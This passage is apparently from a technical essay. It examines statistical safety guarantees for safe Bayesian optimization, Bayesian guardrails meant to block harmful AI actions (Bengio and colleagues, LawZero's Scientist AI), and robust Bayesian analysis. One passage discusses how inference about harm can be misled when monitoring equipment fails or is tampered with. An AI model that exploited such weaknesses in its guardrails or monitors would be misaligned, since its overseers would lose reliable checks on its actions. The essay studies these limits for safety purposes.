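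If the readings are noisy, the guarantee again requires assumptions, namely that the engineer knows an upper limit on how often large errors occur and that the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from recorded noise, which can take a lot of data. For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the chance of a misleading error must be below about 0.42% per trial. Their formula requires at least 130,000 recorded noise values to establish this with 99% confidence.

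Limiting the rate of failure is different from preventing failure. SafeOpt's guarantee with δ = 0.01 allows one search in a hundred to contain any unsafe trials, while SAFE-BOCP's guarantee with α = 0.01 allows ten unsafe trials in every search of 1,000. That is fine for recommending films, one of the applications that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a drone destroyed on its third flight can't make the later safe flights needed to bring its failure rate down to 1%.

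The rate also counts a hard landing and a fire as one violation each. And it covers only the trials, not the setting the engineer finally adopts. SAFE-BOCP picks that setting from a safe set based on the Gaussian process, and may never have tried it.

### What a plainer assumption gains and costs

LoSBO comes closest to what engineers need, because they often know something about slopes beyond what the readings show. They can compare a proposed L with a motor's maximum torque, a detailed simulation or the behaviour of similar machines, and other engineers can dispute the figure. Fiedler and colleagues leave this judgement to practitioners, case by case. As with the norm bound, readings can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it. However, engineers can support L with other evidence, which they cannot at present do for the norm bound.

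The noise limit also holds in some conditions where SafeOpt's theorem does not apply, such as when the air temperature shifted a whole afternoon's readings together. LoSBO requires only that each error be within E, whether or not the errors are related.

However, LoSBO learns less from the same data. Suppose a drone's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 but typically errs by about 0.1. After 100 independent readings at one setting, SafeOpt's margin is 0.063. LoSBO has to subtract 0.5 from the highest reading, which typically leaves a lower limit about 0.25 below the true score. A slope limit is also less informative than a norm bound. In the earlier example with an exact reading of 1.5 at setting 0, a norm bound of 2 confined the score at setting 0.2 to between 1.21 and 1.73. A slope limit of L = 2 alone allows anything from 1.1 to 1.9.

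Engineers can guard against underestimating L by entering a larger value, but each reading then certifies a smaller radius. Doubling L halves that radius, so covering the same range takes about twice as many trials with one dial and about eight times as many with three.

A correct L restricts the engineer most near the edge of stability. Tokmak and colleagues mention a system that multiplies its deviation from equilibrium by a number *a* at every step. The deviation shrinks toward zero if *a* is 0.9999 and grows without limit if *a* is 1.0001. After 10,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has become 0.37 in the first case and 2.72 in the second, so the average slope between the two settings is about 11,750. With an L that large, the reading of 1.0 that certified a radius of 0.3 certifies less than 0.0001, and an engineer who enters the correct constant can hardly change the setting. If the engineer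 enters 3 because the machine has behaved smoothly so far, the radius is useful, but the proof fails where the machine becomes unstable.

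## Does a Bayesian bound on harm survive when the true theory is not among the candidates?

An engineer can list several theories of a machine and use Bayes' rule to weigh them against the data, instead of defending one norm bound or slope limit. This usually works well if the true theory is on the list. If it is missing, the posterior can assign very high probability to a false theory.

In the earlier valve example, the engineer considered an optimistic theory that the valve fails once in 100 uses and a pessimistic one that it fails once in 10. Suppose the real rate is 3 in 100, and the valve fails 30 times in 1,000 uses. If the engineer initially gave each theory a 50% probability, the odds are now about 14 billion to one in favour of the optimistic theory. The engineer is practically certain of a failure rate that is a third of the real one.

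Yet the optimistic theory gives a probability of only about two in ten million to seeing as many as 30 failures in 1,000 uses. The posterior does not show this poor fit because the pessimistic theory, which implies 100 failures, fits even worse. A simple count of failures would reveal the problem, but Bayes' rule does not include such a check.

### The closest candidate

The measure of fit that matters here is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₀ is the true distribution of the data and p is a candidate, it is

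*D(p₀‖p) = E₀[ ln( p₀(z) / p(z) ) ],*

where E₀ is the average over data z from the true process. It is zero if the candidate is exactly right, and it grows when the candidate gives low probabilities to things that happen often. For the valve it is 0.013 per use under the optimistic theory and 0.037 under the pessimistic one. Each use therefore raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.023 on average, and the odds grow exponentially.

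Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data and a countable list of theories that omits the true one, the posterior moves entirely to whichever candidates have the lowest relative entropy. If two candidates tie, it may never settle on one. In one of their examples, the data are tosses of a fair coin, but the list contains only two coins with equal and opposite biases. If those biases are 60% heads and 60% tails, then an excess of 100 heads over tails, which is ordinary after 10,000 tosses, gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one for the coin biased towards heads. Later the excess reverses and the posterior favours the other coin just as strongly, and these reversals continue forever.

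Misspecification can also make the posterior's stated uncertainty wrong. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) studied models with finitely many continuous parameters. For a single parameter and n observations, they prove that under suitable conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(nV), where V measures how sharply the average fit worsens away from the best value. The estimate scatters around the best value with variance D/(nV²), where D is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because D then equals V, but they generally differ when it is misspecified.

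Suppose a model assumes measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% credible set for the mean contains it only 49% of the time, and if it is 10, only 16%. More data do not help, because the credible set and the scatter of the estimate shrink at the same rate. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the set is twice as wide as necessary and almost always contains the mean. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise finds that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. *Variational bagging* (2025) treats unreliable coverage as generally to be expected when a model is misspecified.

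Large models usually require approximate posteriors, but the approximation does not remove the error caused by leaving out the true theory. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that a widely used approximation, like the exact posterior, centres on the value with the lowest relative entropy to the true distribution.

### Good average fit and rare events

The candidate closest to the true theory in relative entropy may still be useful if it is also close in the respect that matters. For safety, that is often the probability of a rare event. Relative entropy averages over all data, most of which are ordinary, so the closest candidate can still misjudge that probability.

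*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows how large the error can be. Suppose the candidates are all the Gaussian (normal) distributions, with any mean and standard deviation. The closest one always has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, whatever the true distribution's shape. Under a Gaussian, a reading at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 2 in a billion. But a distribution that takes its mean value 35 times out of 36, and otherwise lies exactly six standard deviations above or below it equally often, has the same mean and variance. Under that distribution, the probability of such a reading is 1 in 36, about 14 million times the Gaussian figure.

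Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since even a moderate number of readings would show that such data are not Gaussian. They worry more about distributions that look Gaussian in the middle but have fatter tails. Suppose a machine's readings are Gaussian except that one run in 100,000 is off by ten standard deviations. The variance barely changes, but six-sigma events are about 5,000 times as likely as the fitted Gaussian implies. An engineer who records 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing none of these outliers.

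Even when the rare events appear in the data, the posterior may favour a theory that gets their rate badly wrong. Suppose each run produces an ordinary reading and a record of whether there was a disaster, and the true disaster rate is 1 in 100,000. Theory A describes the ordinary readings perfectly but puts the disaster rate at 1 in 10 million. Theory B has the right disaster rate but overstates the standard deviation of the ordinary readings by 1%. The relative entropy per run is 0.000036 for A and 0.000098 for B, so A is closer to the truth by that measure. After a million runs with ten disasters and otherwise typical readings, the odds are about 10²⁷ to one in favour of A.

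An engineer who cared about disasters would choose B, but the posterior favours A because A's slightly better descriptions of a million ordinary readings outweigh its ten bad failures.

### When the posterior misses the closest candidate

Convergence to the closest candidate also needs certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple regression problem where this convergence fails. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. If it lands tails, the point is (0, 0). The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x.

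The flat line y = 0 is the best candidate and one of the simplest, and it has substantial prior weight. But as the data accumulate, the posterior moves to more and more complicated curves that predict badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the flat line. The problem disappeared when Grünwald and van Ommen gave every point the same noise variance, as the model assumes.

This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over many curves. Curves that agree at x = 0 and diverge elsewhere can together imitate noise that is small at 0 and large elsewhere, which no single candidate can do. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the best candidate does, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the complicated curves as a result, even though they predict y poorly.

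Grünwald and van Ommen repair this with a learning rate η (eta), an exponent that weakens the data:

*P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)^η.*

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and setting η = 0 keeps the posterior equal to the prior. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, sets η from the data. In one example it set η to about 0.4, so 100 data points had roughly the weight that 40 would have in an ordinary analysis. In their experiments, SafeBayes predicted much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. They leave open how often such failures occur in real data.

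The SafeBayes repair recovers the best candidate, but that candidate is still wrong. It assumes equal noise at every point, so away from x = 0 it understates the variance by half. A 95% prediction interval there contains only 83% of the readings. SafeBayes improves the average prediction, but a safety engineer relying on it would still underestimate the risk.

### Blocking an action when any plausible theory predicts harm

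Bengio and colleagues want to use Bayesian inference as a guardrail that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. The obvious estimate, an average of the probability of harm over all theories weighted by the posterior, can be low even when the correct theory predicts harm, because that theory may have little posterior weight.

After the valve had worked 20 times in a row, for example, the average probability of failure on the next use was 2.2%, but the pessimistic theory, under which the probability was 10%, still had a posterior of 13%. A 5% limit applied to the average would permit the next use. Bengio and colleagues propose applying the limit to the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain sufficiently plausible, which would block it. They prove two main versions of the bound.

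Proposition 3.3 covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. It requires a countable list of distinct theories and a prior weight above zero for the true one. Let τ (tau) be the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, N, the following always holds:

*P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | τ).*

The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior among the candidates once there are enough data. The product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large for τ as for the true theory. Since τ's posterior is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as large.

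Nobody knows when N has been reached, because N depends on the true theory. The "dishonest" confidence bands of Hoffmann and Nickl have the same drawback. Before N is reached, the bound can fail. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 90% and a probability of harm of 2%, and the true theory has a posterior of 10% and a probability of harm of 15%. Multiplying posterior by probability of harm gives 0.018 for the false theory and 0.015 for the true one, so the guardrail uses the false theory's 2% when the actual probability is 15%.

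An agent that learns as it acts also changes the data it will see, so its observations are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Proposition 4.5 covers this case and holds from the first observation. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep theory i if

*P(i | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of i and all theories ranked above it).*

The user chooses α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

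*P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | i) among the theories kept.*

The proof shows that the true theory probably never leaves the set. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, so W is large when the truth looks implausible. By Bayes' rule, a new observation z multiplies W by m(z)/p₀(z), where p₀(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by the current posterior. Since z comes from the true theory, the expected value of this factor is

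*Σ p₀(z) · m(z)/p₀(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,*

with the sum running over every z that is possible under the true theory. On average, then, W never increases. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and it behaves like the gambler's fortune in the proof of the Gaussian process bound. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior weight. That is more than α, and since the total posterior cannot exceed 1, the theory stays in the set.

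Each theory of the valve has a prior of one half, so with δ = 0.01 the engineer needs α below 0.005. If α is only just below that, the guardrail keeps the pessimistic theory until the valve has worked 56 times in a row. A valve that really fails one time in 10 has about a 0.3% chance of doing this, which is within the 1% that δ allows.

### How small α has to be

The valve has only two candidate theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. Modeling how the world responds to an AI system would require a much longer list. A common way to weight an unlimited list is to halve a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α must be below roughly 10⁻³⁰³. A realistic theory would be far longer, since 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of plain text.

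Nobody can choose α correctly without knowing a lower limit on the weight of the true theory. With a finite list and equal weights, the engineer knows this weight if the true theory is on the list. With weights based on length, the engineer needs an upper limit on the length of the true theory, which the data cannot supply. This upper limit plays the same role as the norm bound B in SafeOpt.

A very small α is cautious, but it makes the guardrail useless. A theory might agree with the true one about everything so far but use 200 extra bits to add that the next use of the valve will cause an explosion. Its posterior would then be 2⁻²⁰⁰ (about 10⁻⁶⁰) times that of the true theory, and no past observation can lower this ratio because both theories gave every past observation the same probability. With α near 10⁻³⁰³, the guardrail would keep this theory and block the valve. A similar addition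 is possible for almost any action, so the guardrail would block almost everything.

The hidden dip in the machine's score posed the same problem, and a bound on the score's slope ruled out such a dip. Here the prior makes the explosion theory very improbable, but the condition on α ensures that the guardrail still accounts for that theory.

A better proof could barely improve the limit on the posterior, because Bengio and colleagues construct cases in which the posterior of the true theory drops almost to δ times its prior weight with probability δ and stays there. Their other bound avoids α but divides by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. With 1,024 theories, this division multiplies the product of posterior and probability of harm by more than 100,000, so the bound often exceeds 1.

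### When the true theory has no weight

If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, δ times that weight is also zero, so no positive α is below it. W is infinite from the start, so Ville's inequality cannot bound it. The guardrail still produces numbers, but no theorem connects them to the real probability of harm.

A list that omits the true theory can still give a safe answer. If at least one of the retained theories overstates the danger, the highest estimate will be high enough. But if every theory on the list understates it, no choice of α can help. For example, the worn valve fails every other time, but the engineer's two theories never give a figure above 10%.

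In other cases the guardrail starts out safe and becomes unsafe as it learns. For the valve that fails 3 times in 100, the highest estimate is 10% at first, well above the true rate. After 1,000 uses with 30 failures, the 10% theory has a posterior of less than one in 10 billion and drops out. The guardrail now uses 1%, and further data will only raise the posterior of the 1% theory. Proposition 3.3 has the same weakness. When the true theory is not among the candidates, the proposition's argument still limits the probability of harm under the closest candidate, but not under the true theory.

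The supermartingale argument extends to a nearly correct theory if that theory gives every possible record at least a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of its true probability. This candidate stays in the set if α is ten times smaller than the candidate's prior weight would otherwise require. But a small error in each observation multiplies over time, so no fixed fraction covers an error that continues indefinitely. The optimistic valve theory gives a typical record of 100 uses about a quarter of its true probability, and a typical record of 1,000 uses about two millionths. Even if the candidate stays in the set, the guardrail's safety depends on how accurately that candidate estimates harm.

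Bengio and colleagues describe another way the data can mislead inference. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm has occurred, and a rival predicts whether the monitoring equipment has recorded harm. As long as the equipment works, both give the same predictions, so their relative weights stay where the prior put them. If the equipment fails, the new data come from the faulty record, and the theory about real harm loses weight to its rival just when it is needed. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to be in the set until that first failure. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the equipment as harmful, the guardrail may then block the action that would cause the failure. This works only if that theory is among the candidates and someone has described tampering correctly.

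### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses among 10 actions up to 25 times. Each action has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines which of these features bring reward. An action's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each actual reward adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. An agent that learns to seek high rewards therefore risks an explosion, much as a firm might pursue profit at the expense of safety.

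There are 1,024 possible hidden lists. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every reward. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails with different limits on the permitted probability of harm:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm (known only to the experimenters) | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
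| Average over the posterior | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with a higher limit, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| Proposition 4.5, α close to 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocks almost every action |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α close to 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely blocks anything |
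| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

A limit of 10% is unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because a 10% risk repeated 25 times destroys the agent in 93% of episodes. At the middle values of α, which matter more for the proposal, the cautious guardrail had no clear advantage over simply averaging. The theorem gives no assurance once α reaches 1/1,024.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. When α was large, this happened considerably more often than the theorem requires. But the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% true probability of harm, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

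In all of these tests, the hidden list was drawn with equal probability from the 1,024 lists that the agent considered, and the agent gave each list equal weight at the start. The agent also knew the size of the noise. The experiment therefore measures how much caution reduces the agent's performance when the assumptions hold, and it gives no evidence about what happens when the true theory is not among the candidates.

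Raising the standard deviation of the noise to 2, while leaving it at 1 in all 1,024 theories, would supply that evidence. For an action whose average reward is 3 below the threshold, an agent that has correctly identified the hidden list would put the probability of an explosion at 0.13%, when it would really be 6.7%. Over 25 such actions, the real risk of at least one explosion would be 82%, compared with 3% under the theories.

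Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems. One is how to limit excessive caution, for which they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The others are how to compute the posterior for a large set of theories, find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough to block an action, replace complete theories of the world with partial explanations, assign probabilities to harms described in ordinary language, and correct for the errors of a neural network that estimates all this. Partial explanations are the most relevant to a missing theory, since they might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

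### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the idea further under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's planned action will cause harm. The paper warns that the estimate becomes undefined if the scenario has a probability of effectively zero, and recommends caution in such cases. Bayes' rule does not define the probability of harm given an event that the prior has ruled out.

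*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. This predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the network can explain what people write without adopting their aims. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

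This design takes up several of the open problems. It states harm in ordinary language and uses a second trained component, the Explainer, to propose a few relevant statements in place of a complete theory. The safety theorem addresses errors in the network. Training could end with any of a huge number of possible predictors, and the theorem limits the chance that it ends with a dangerous one. Group the possible predictors by how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

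*P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.*

If the share is at most C × R in every group, it is at most C × R overall. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

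They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a predictor that wrongly treats growing reliance on a chatbot as harmless may misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The relevant probability is then that of the one mistake. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Testers can refute a claim that R is low by finding many dangerous predictors in a group, but failing to find them does not prove the claim.

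The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than the truth, so a predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded use is too risky according to the posterior. In the valve example, the true failure rate is 3%, but the posterior has settled on 1%. A predictor that reports 1% matches the posterior exactly, so its underestimate does not count as a danger under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". They must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit, because the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total.

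They do have an answer to the problem of zero weight. Their list of theories includes causal models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, and each has a prior weight above zero. Since a computer program can express every known scientific model, they consider it reasonable to require that at least one correct model is on the list. That requirement is much more plausible here than for 1,024 lists of zeros and ones. But their suggested prior favours short descriptions, so a long true theory would have a tiny weight, and the 2024 bound would again need an α so small that the guardrail blocks almost everything.

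The 2026 guardrail doesn't need α because it no longer searches for the most alarming plausible theory. Instead, it uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability, which is an average over theories, with a conservative threshold. In the valve example, this lowers the estimate after 20 successful uses from 10% to 2.2%. A strict enough threshold would still block the valve, but the designer would have to choose it without the earlier theorem's assurance that one of the estimates is at least as high as the true probability.

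LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and says the argument does not cover honest one-off mistakes or deliberate misuse. That description is more accurate than the phrase "strong safety guarantees" on LawZero's home page.

One of the paper's requirements is especially hard to check. Every future event must share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that the predictor can learn the mechanism from existing data. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, but less obviously so for how millions of people will respond to the predictor's advice. No data from before the predictor is deployed can show whether their responses will follow a mechanism already in the training data.

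## Does reasoning with many priors and models at once solve the problem?

The Bayesian bounds in the previous section depended on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knew. An engineer can instead use a set of priors. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field that takes this approach as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs." The engineer updates each prior by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of harm. If even the highest is acceptable, the engineer doesn't need to know which prior in the set is right.

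*Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) traces the idea of using many priors to the statistician I. J. Good and credits Huber with an early calculation, in 1973, of the range of a posterior probability. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a later version by Wasserman, who called the set of priors an "envelope". According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014), the field was very active until the mid-1990s, but interest then declined, mainly because faster computation let statisticians fit much more flexible models.

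### Contaminated priors

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the set of all priors of the form

*π = (1 − ε)·π₀ + ε·q.*

Here π₀ is the engineer's main prior, ε is the share of it that might be wrong, and q is the "contamination", which in the simplest version may be any distribution at all. For an event A, such as "the failure rate is at least 0.001", the highest posterior probability over the whole set is

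*upper P(A | data) = [ (1 − ε)·m₀·P₀(A | data) + ε·L ] / [ (1 − ε)·m₀ + ε·L ].*

P₀(A | data) is the posterior probability of A under the main prior alone, m₀ is the probability that the main prior gave to the data, and L is the highest probability that any theory in A gives to the data. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) contains a short derivation. Contamination placed on theories outside A can only lower the posterior probability of A, so the q that raises it most lies entirely inside A, on the theory that fits the data best. The lowest probability follows the same way, with the contamination placed outside A.

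Suppose the main prior is certain that a system fails once in a billion trials, and ε = 0.01. The system then passes 1,000 trials without a failure. The main prior gave this record a probability of practically 1. Among failure rates of at least 0.001, the rate 0.001 fits best and gives the record a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368. Since P₀(A | data) is zero, the upper probability is

*0.01 × 0.368 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.368) = 0.0037.*

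A different doubt is that the system behaves perfectly in every test and fails only in deployment. This theory gives a clean record a probability of 1, just as the main prior does, so the formula yields 0.01 × 1 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.01 for any number of trials.

| Clean trials | Upper probability that the failure rate is at least 0.001 | Upper probability that the system fails only in deployment |
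|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 |

In safety work, the method is mainly useful for separating the doubts that testing can reduce from those it cannot, and for showing how much testing the reducible ones need. A single prior hides this difference, because if an engineer gives the hidden failure a weight of zero, it drops out of the rest of the analysis.

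The range can also become very wide. If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the main prior gave that record a probability of only about one in a million, so the contamination q dominates the posterior. The upper probability of a failure rate of at least 0.001 rises to 0.9997, while the lower one stays at 0, because q could just as well put all its probability on a rate of 0.0009. This wide range is reasonable, because one failure in 1,000 trials cannot show whether the rate is above or below 0.001, and the only prior opinion in the set has proved badly wrong.

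All these figures depend on the likelihood being correct. If the monitoring equipment detects only one failure in ten, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 passes 1,000 trials with probability 0.90, and the upper probability is 0.009 instead of 0.0037. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends an older bound by Wasserman and Kadane to cover this problem, letting both the prior and the likelihood vary over a set. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) applies the idea to a machine-learning model, with one contamination share for the prior and another for the likelihood, so the engineer has to justify both.

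### The price of allowing every alternative

Contamination fixes one defect of the guardrail in the previous section. That guardrail gave a long theory a tiny prior weight because the weights of all the theories had to sum to 1. In a contamination class, each prior can put its whole ε on a different theory, so every theory, however long, has a weight of at least 1% under some prior in the set.

Absurd theories also benefit. The theory that the next use of the valve will cause an explosion now has an upper probability of 1%, which no number of safe uses can lower. If the engineer permits a risk of at most 0.1%, the rule blocks every action.

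The problem is worse when the data are random. Suppose each of 20 trials produces a harmless reading, high or low, and the main prior treats the two as equally likely. Any particular record of readings then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, under that prior. The unrestricted set also includes a theory under which the observed record, followed by a disaster, was certain. Nobody would have proposed that theory before seeing the readings, but because the set includes it, the upper probability of disaster is 0.9999 with ε = 0.01.

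Berger and Berliner therefore also study narrower sets, such as those where the contaminated prior must still have a single peak. An example by Sivaganesan shows the effect of this restriction. It uses ε = 0.1, a normal prior centred on 0 with variance 2, and one reading with noise variance 1. For a reading of 1, the interval that has 95% probability under the main prior has a probability between 94.5% and 95.1% across the single-peaked set. For a reading of 3, which fits the prior badly, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%. If any contamination is allowed, the formulas above give 86% to 96% for the first reading and 55% to 97% for the second.

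The narrower range is more useful, but it depends on assuming that the prior has a single peak, which may be wrong in safety. For example, an engineer who thinks a machine is probably very reliable but may have one serious design fault has a prior with two peaks.

### Brittleness

In the contamination class, the prior varies while each theory's predictions stay fixed. Owhadi and colleagues asked what happens if the predictions can also vary very slightly.

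They take a Bayesian model and allow every model within some chosen distance of it. One of their distances is total variation, familiar from conformal prediction. The other, the Prokhorov metric, also tolerates small shifts in the outcomes themselves. Their theorem needs one weak condition, that a sufficiently small interval around any point has negligible probability under every candidate in the original model. Then, for any permitted distance above zero, there is a resolution such that if the instrument records the readings more finely than this,

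*lowest posterior value ≤ lowest value possible under the prior, and*

*highest posterior value ≥ highest value possible under the prior.*

This holds for any number of readings, whatever their values. Two engineers with nearly indistinguishable models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Owhadi and colleagues call this *brittleness*. An open-minded prior, one with some weight near every candidate, makes this worse. It lets a correct model converge on the truth in the long run, but it also makes the range of possible values, and so the range of conclusions, as wide as the candidates allow.

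They show the mechanism with a small example. An unknown distribution lies on the interval from 0 to 1, and the aim is to estimate its mean from one reading, which is 0.5. Model *a* has a parameter θ, and all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely in advance. The probability lies near 0 if θ is close to 0, and near 1 if θ is close to 1. By symmetry, the estimate after the reading is 0.5.

Model *b* is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it has a narrow gap around 0.5 in which the density is a billion times lower. If the gap is 0.001 wide, the probabilities that the two models assign to any event never differ by more than 0.001. But the reading fell into the gap, so under model *b* it is almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. The posterior therefore concentrates on those values, and the estimate of the mean is close to 1. A third model, which has the gap for every θ above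 0.001 instead, gives an estimate close to 0.

Brittleness can also arise without perturbing a particular model. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) considers an analyst who specifies prior beliefs about finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its mean, the mean of its squares and so on up to the k-th power, and leaves everything else open. As the data are measured more finely, the posterior estimate of the mean can be anything from 0 to 1, however large k is.

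For one reading, an explicit bound shows how fine the resolution has to be. If δ is the precision of the reading, and prior beliefs about the k features are uniform, the highest posterior value is at least

*1 − 4e·(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)),*

where e is 2.718. With k = 1, this exceeds 0.9 once the instrument is accurate to about one part in a million. With k = 5, it takes a precision of about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. Brittleness may well set in earlier than the bound proves, but Owhadi and colleagues themselves note that for a fixed resolution the result suggests no brittleness when k is large enough.

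### Learning and robustness

An obvious remedy is to exclude models that make the observed data extremely improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this remedy on a problem that resembles a safety problem. Readings lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know the probability that a reading is 0.75 or higher. Beforehand, the analyst knows only that the mean of the unknown distribution, averaged over the prior, is 0.375.

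Before any data are observed, the highest possible answer is 0.5. The worst prior gives half its weight to a dangerous distribution concentrated at 0.75 and half to a harmless one concentrated at 0. If every candidate's probability for the observed data must lie within a factor α of some reference value, then setting α = 1 makes all candidates give the data the same probability. The answer then stays at 0.5, but only because the analyst can learn nothing from the data.

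If α = 2, the dangerous candidate may give the data twice the reference probability and the harmless one half of it. The odds between them were even, and the data multiply them by four, so the upper value rises to 4/5. In general it is

*1 / (1 + 1/α²),*

which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10, regardless of the number of readings. If the tolerance applies to each reading separately, as a factor γ, the odds become γ²ⁿ after n readings. With a tolerance of only 1% per reading, 500 readings push the upper value to 0.99995.

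Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic. Data can change a conclusion only if different theories assign the data different probabilities, and anyone free to adjust those probabilities can move the conclusion in either direction. This is true of their set of models, but learning and robustness went together in the table of clean trials, where the upper probability over all priors in the set fell from 0.01 to 0.0000005. This was possible because a failure rate of 0.001 fixed the probability of a clean trial at 0.999 for every prior in the set. An engineer who can defend that link between the theory and the data can learn from tests without committing to one prior.

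### When evidence widens the range

Robust Bayesian analysis has a related difficulty called *dilation*, in which new evidence widens the bounds. Owhadi and colleagues regard brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

Suppose that one in ten of a supplier's valves is faulty. A lamp on the test bench should light up for faulty valves, but it may have been wired the wrong way round, in which case it lights up for sound ones. The engineer has no idea how likely this is and allows every probability from 0 to 1. Before the test, the probability that a given valve is faulty is exactly 10%. If the lamp lights up, the probability is anywhere from 0% (the wiring is certainly wrong) to 100% (it is certainly right). If the lamp stays dark, the range is the same, so the engineer knows before the test that either result will replace the precise 10% with a range from 0 to 100%.

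This has odd consequences for decisions. Watson and Holmes describe a rule by Gilboa and Schmeidler, *maxmin expected utility*, which judges each action by its expected result under the least favourable prior in the set. An engineer might accept valves with up to a 20% risk of a fault and judge that risk by its worst case. She would accept this valve before the test and reject it afterwards whatever the lamp did, so by that rule she would do better not to look at the lamp.

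Some knowledge of the wiring solves the problem. If the wiring is correct with a probability of at least 90%, the probability of a fault is 50% to 100% when the lamp is lit and at most 1.2% when it is dark. To learn anything from the test, the engineer needs evidence about the lamp from another source.

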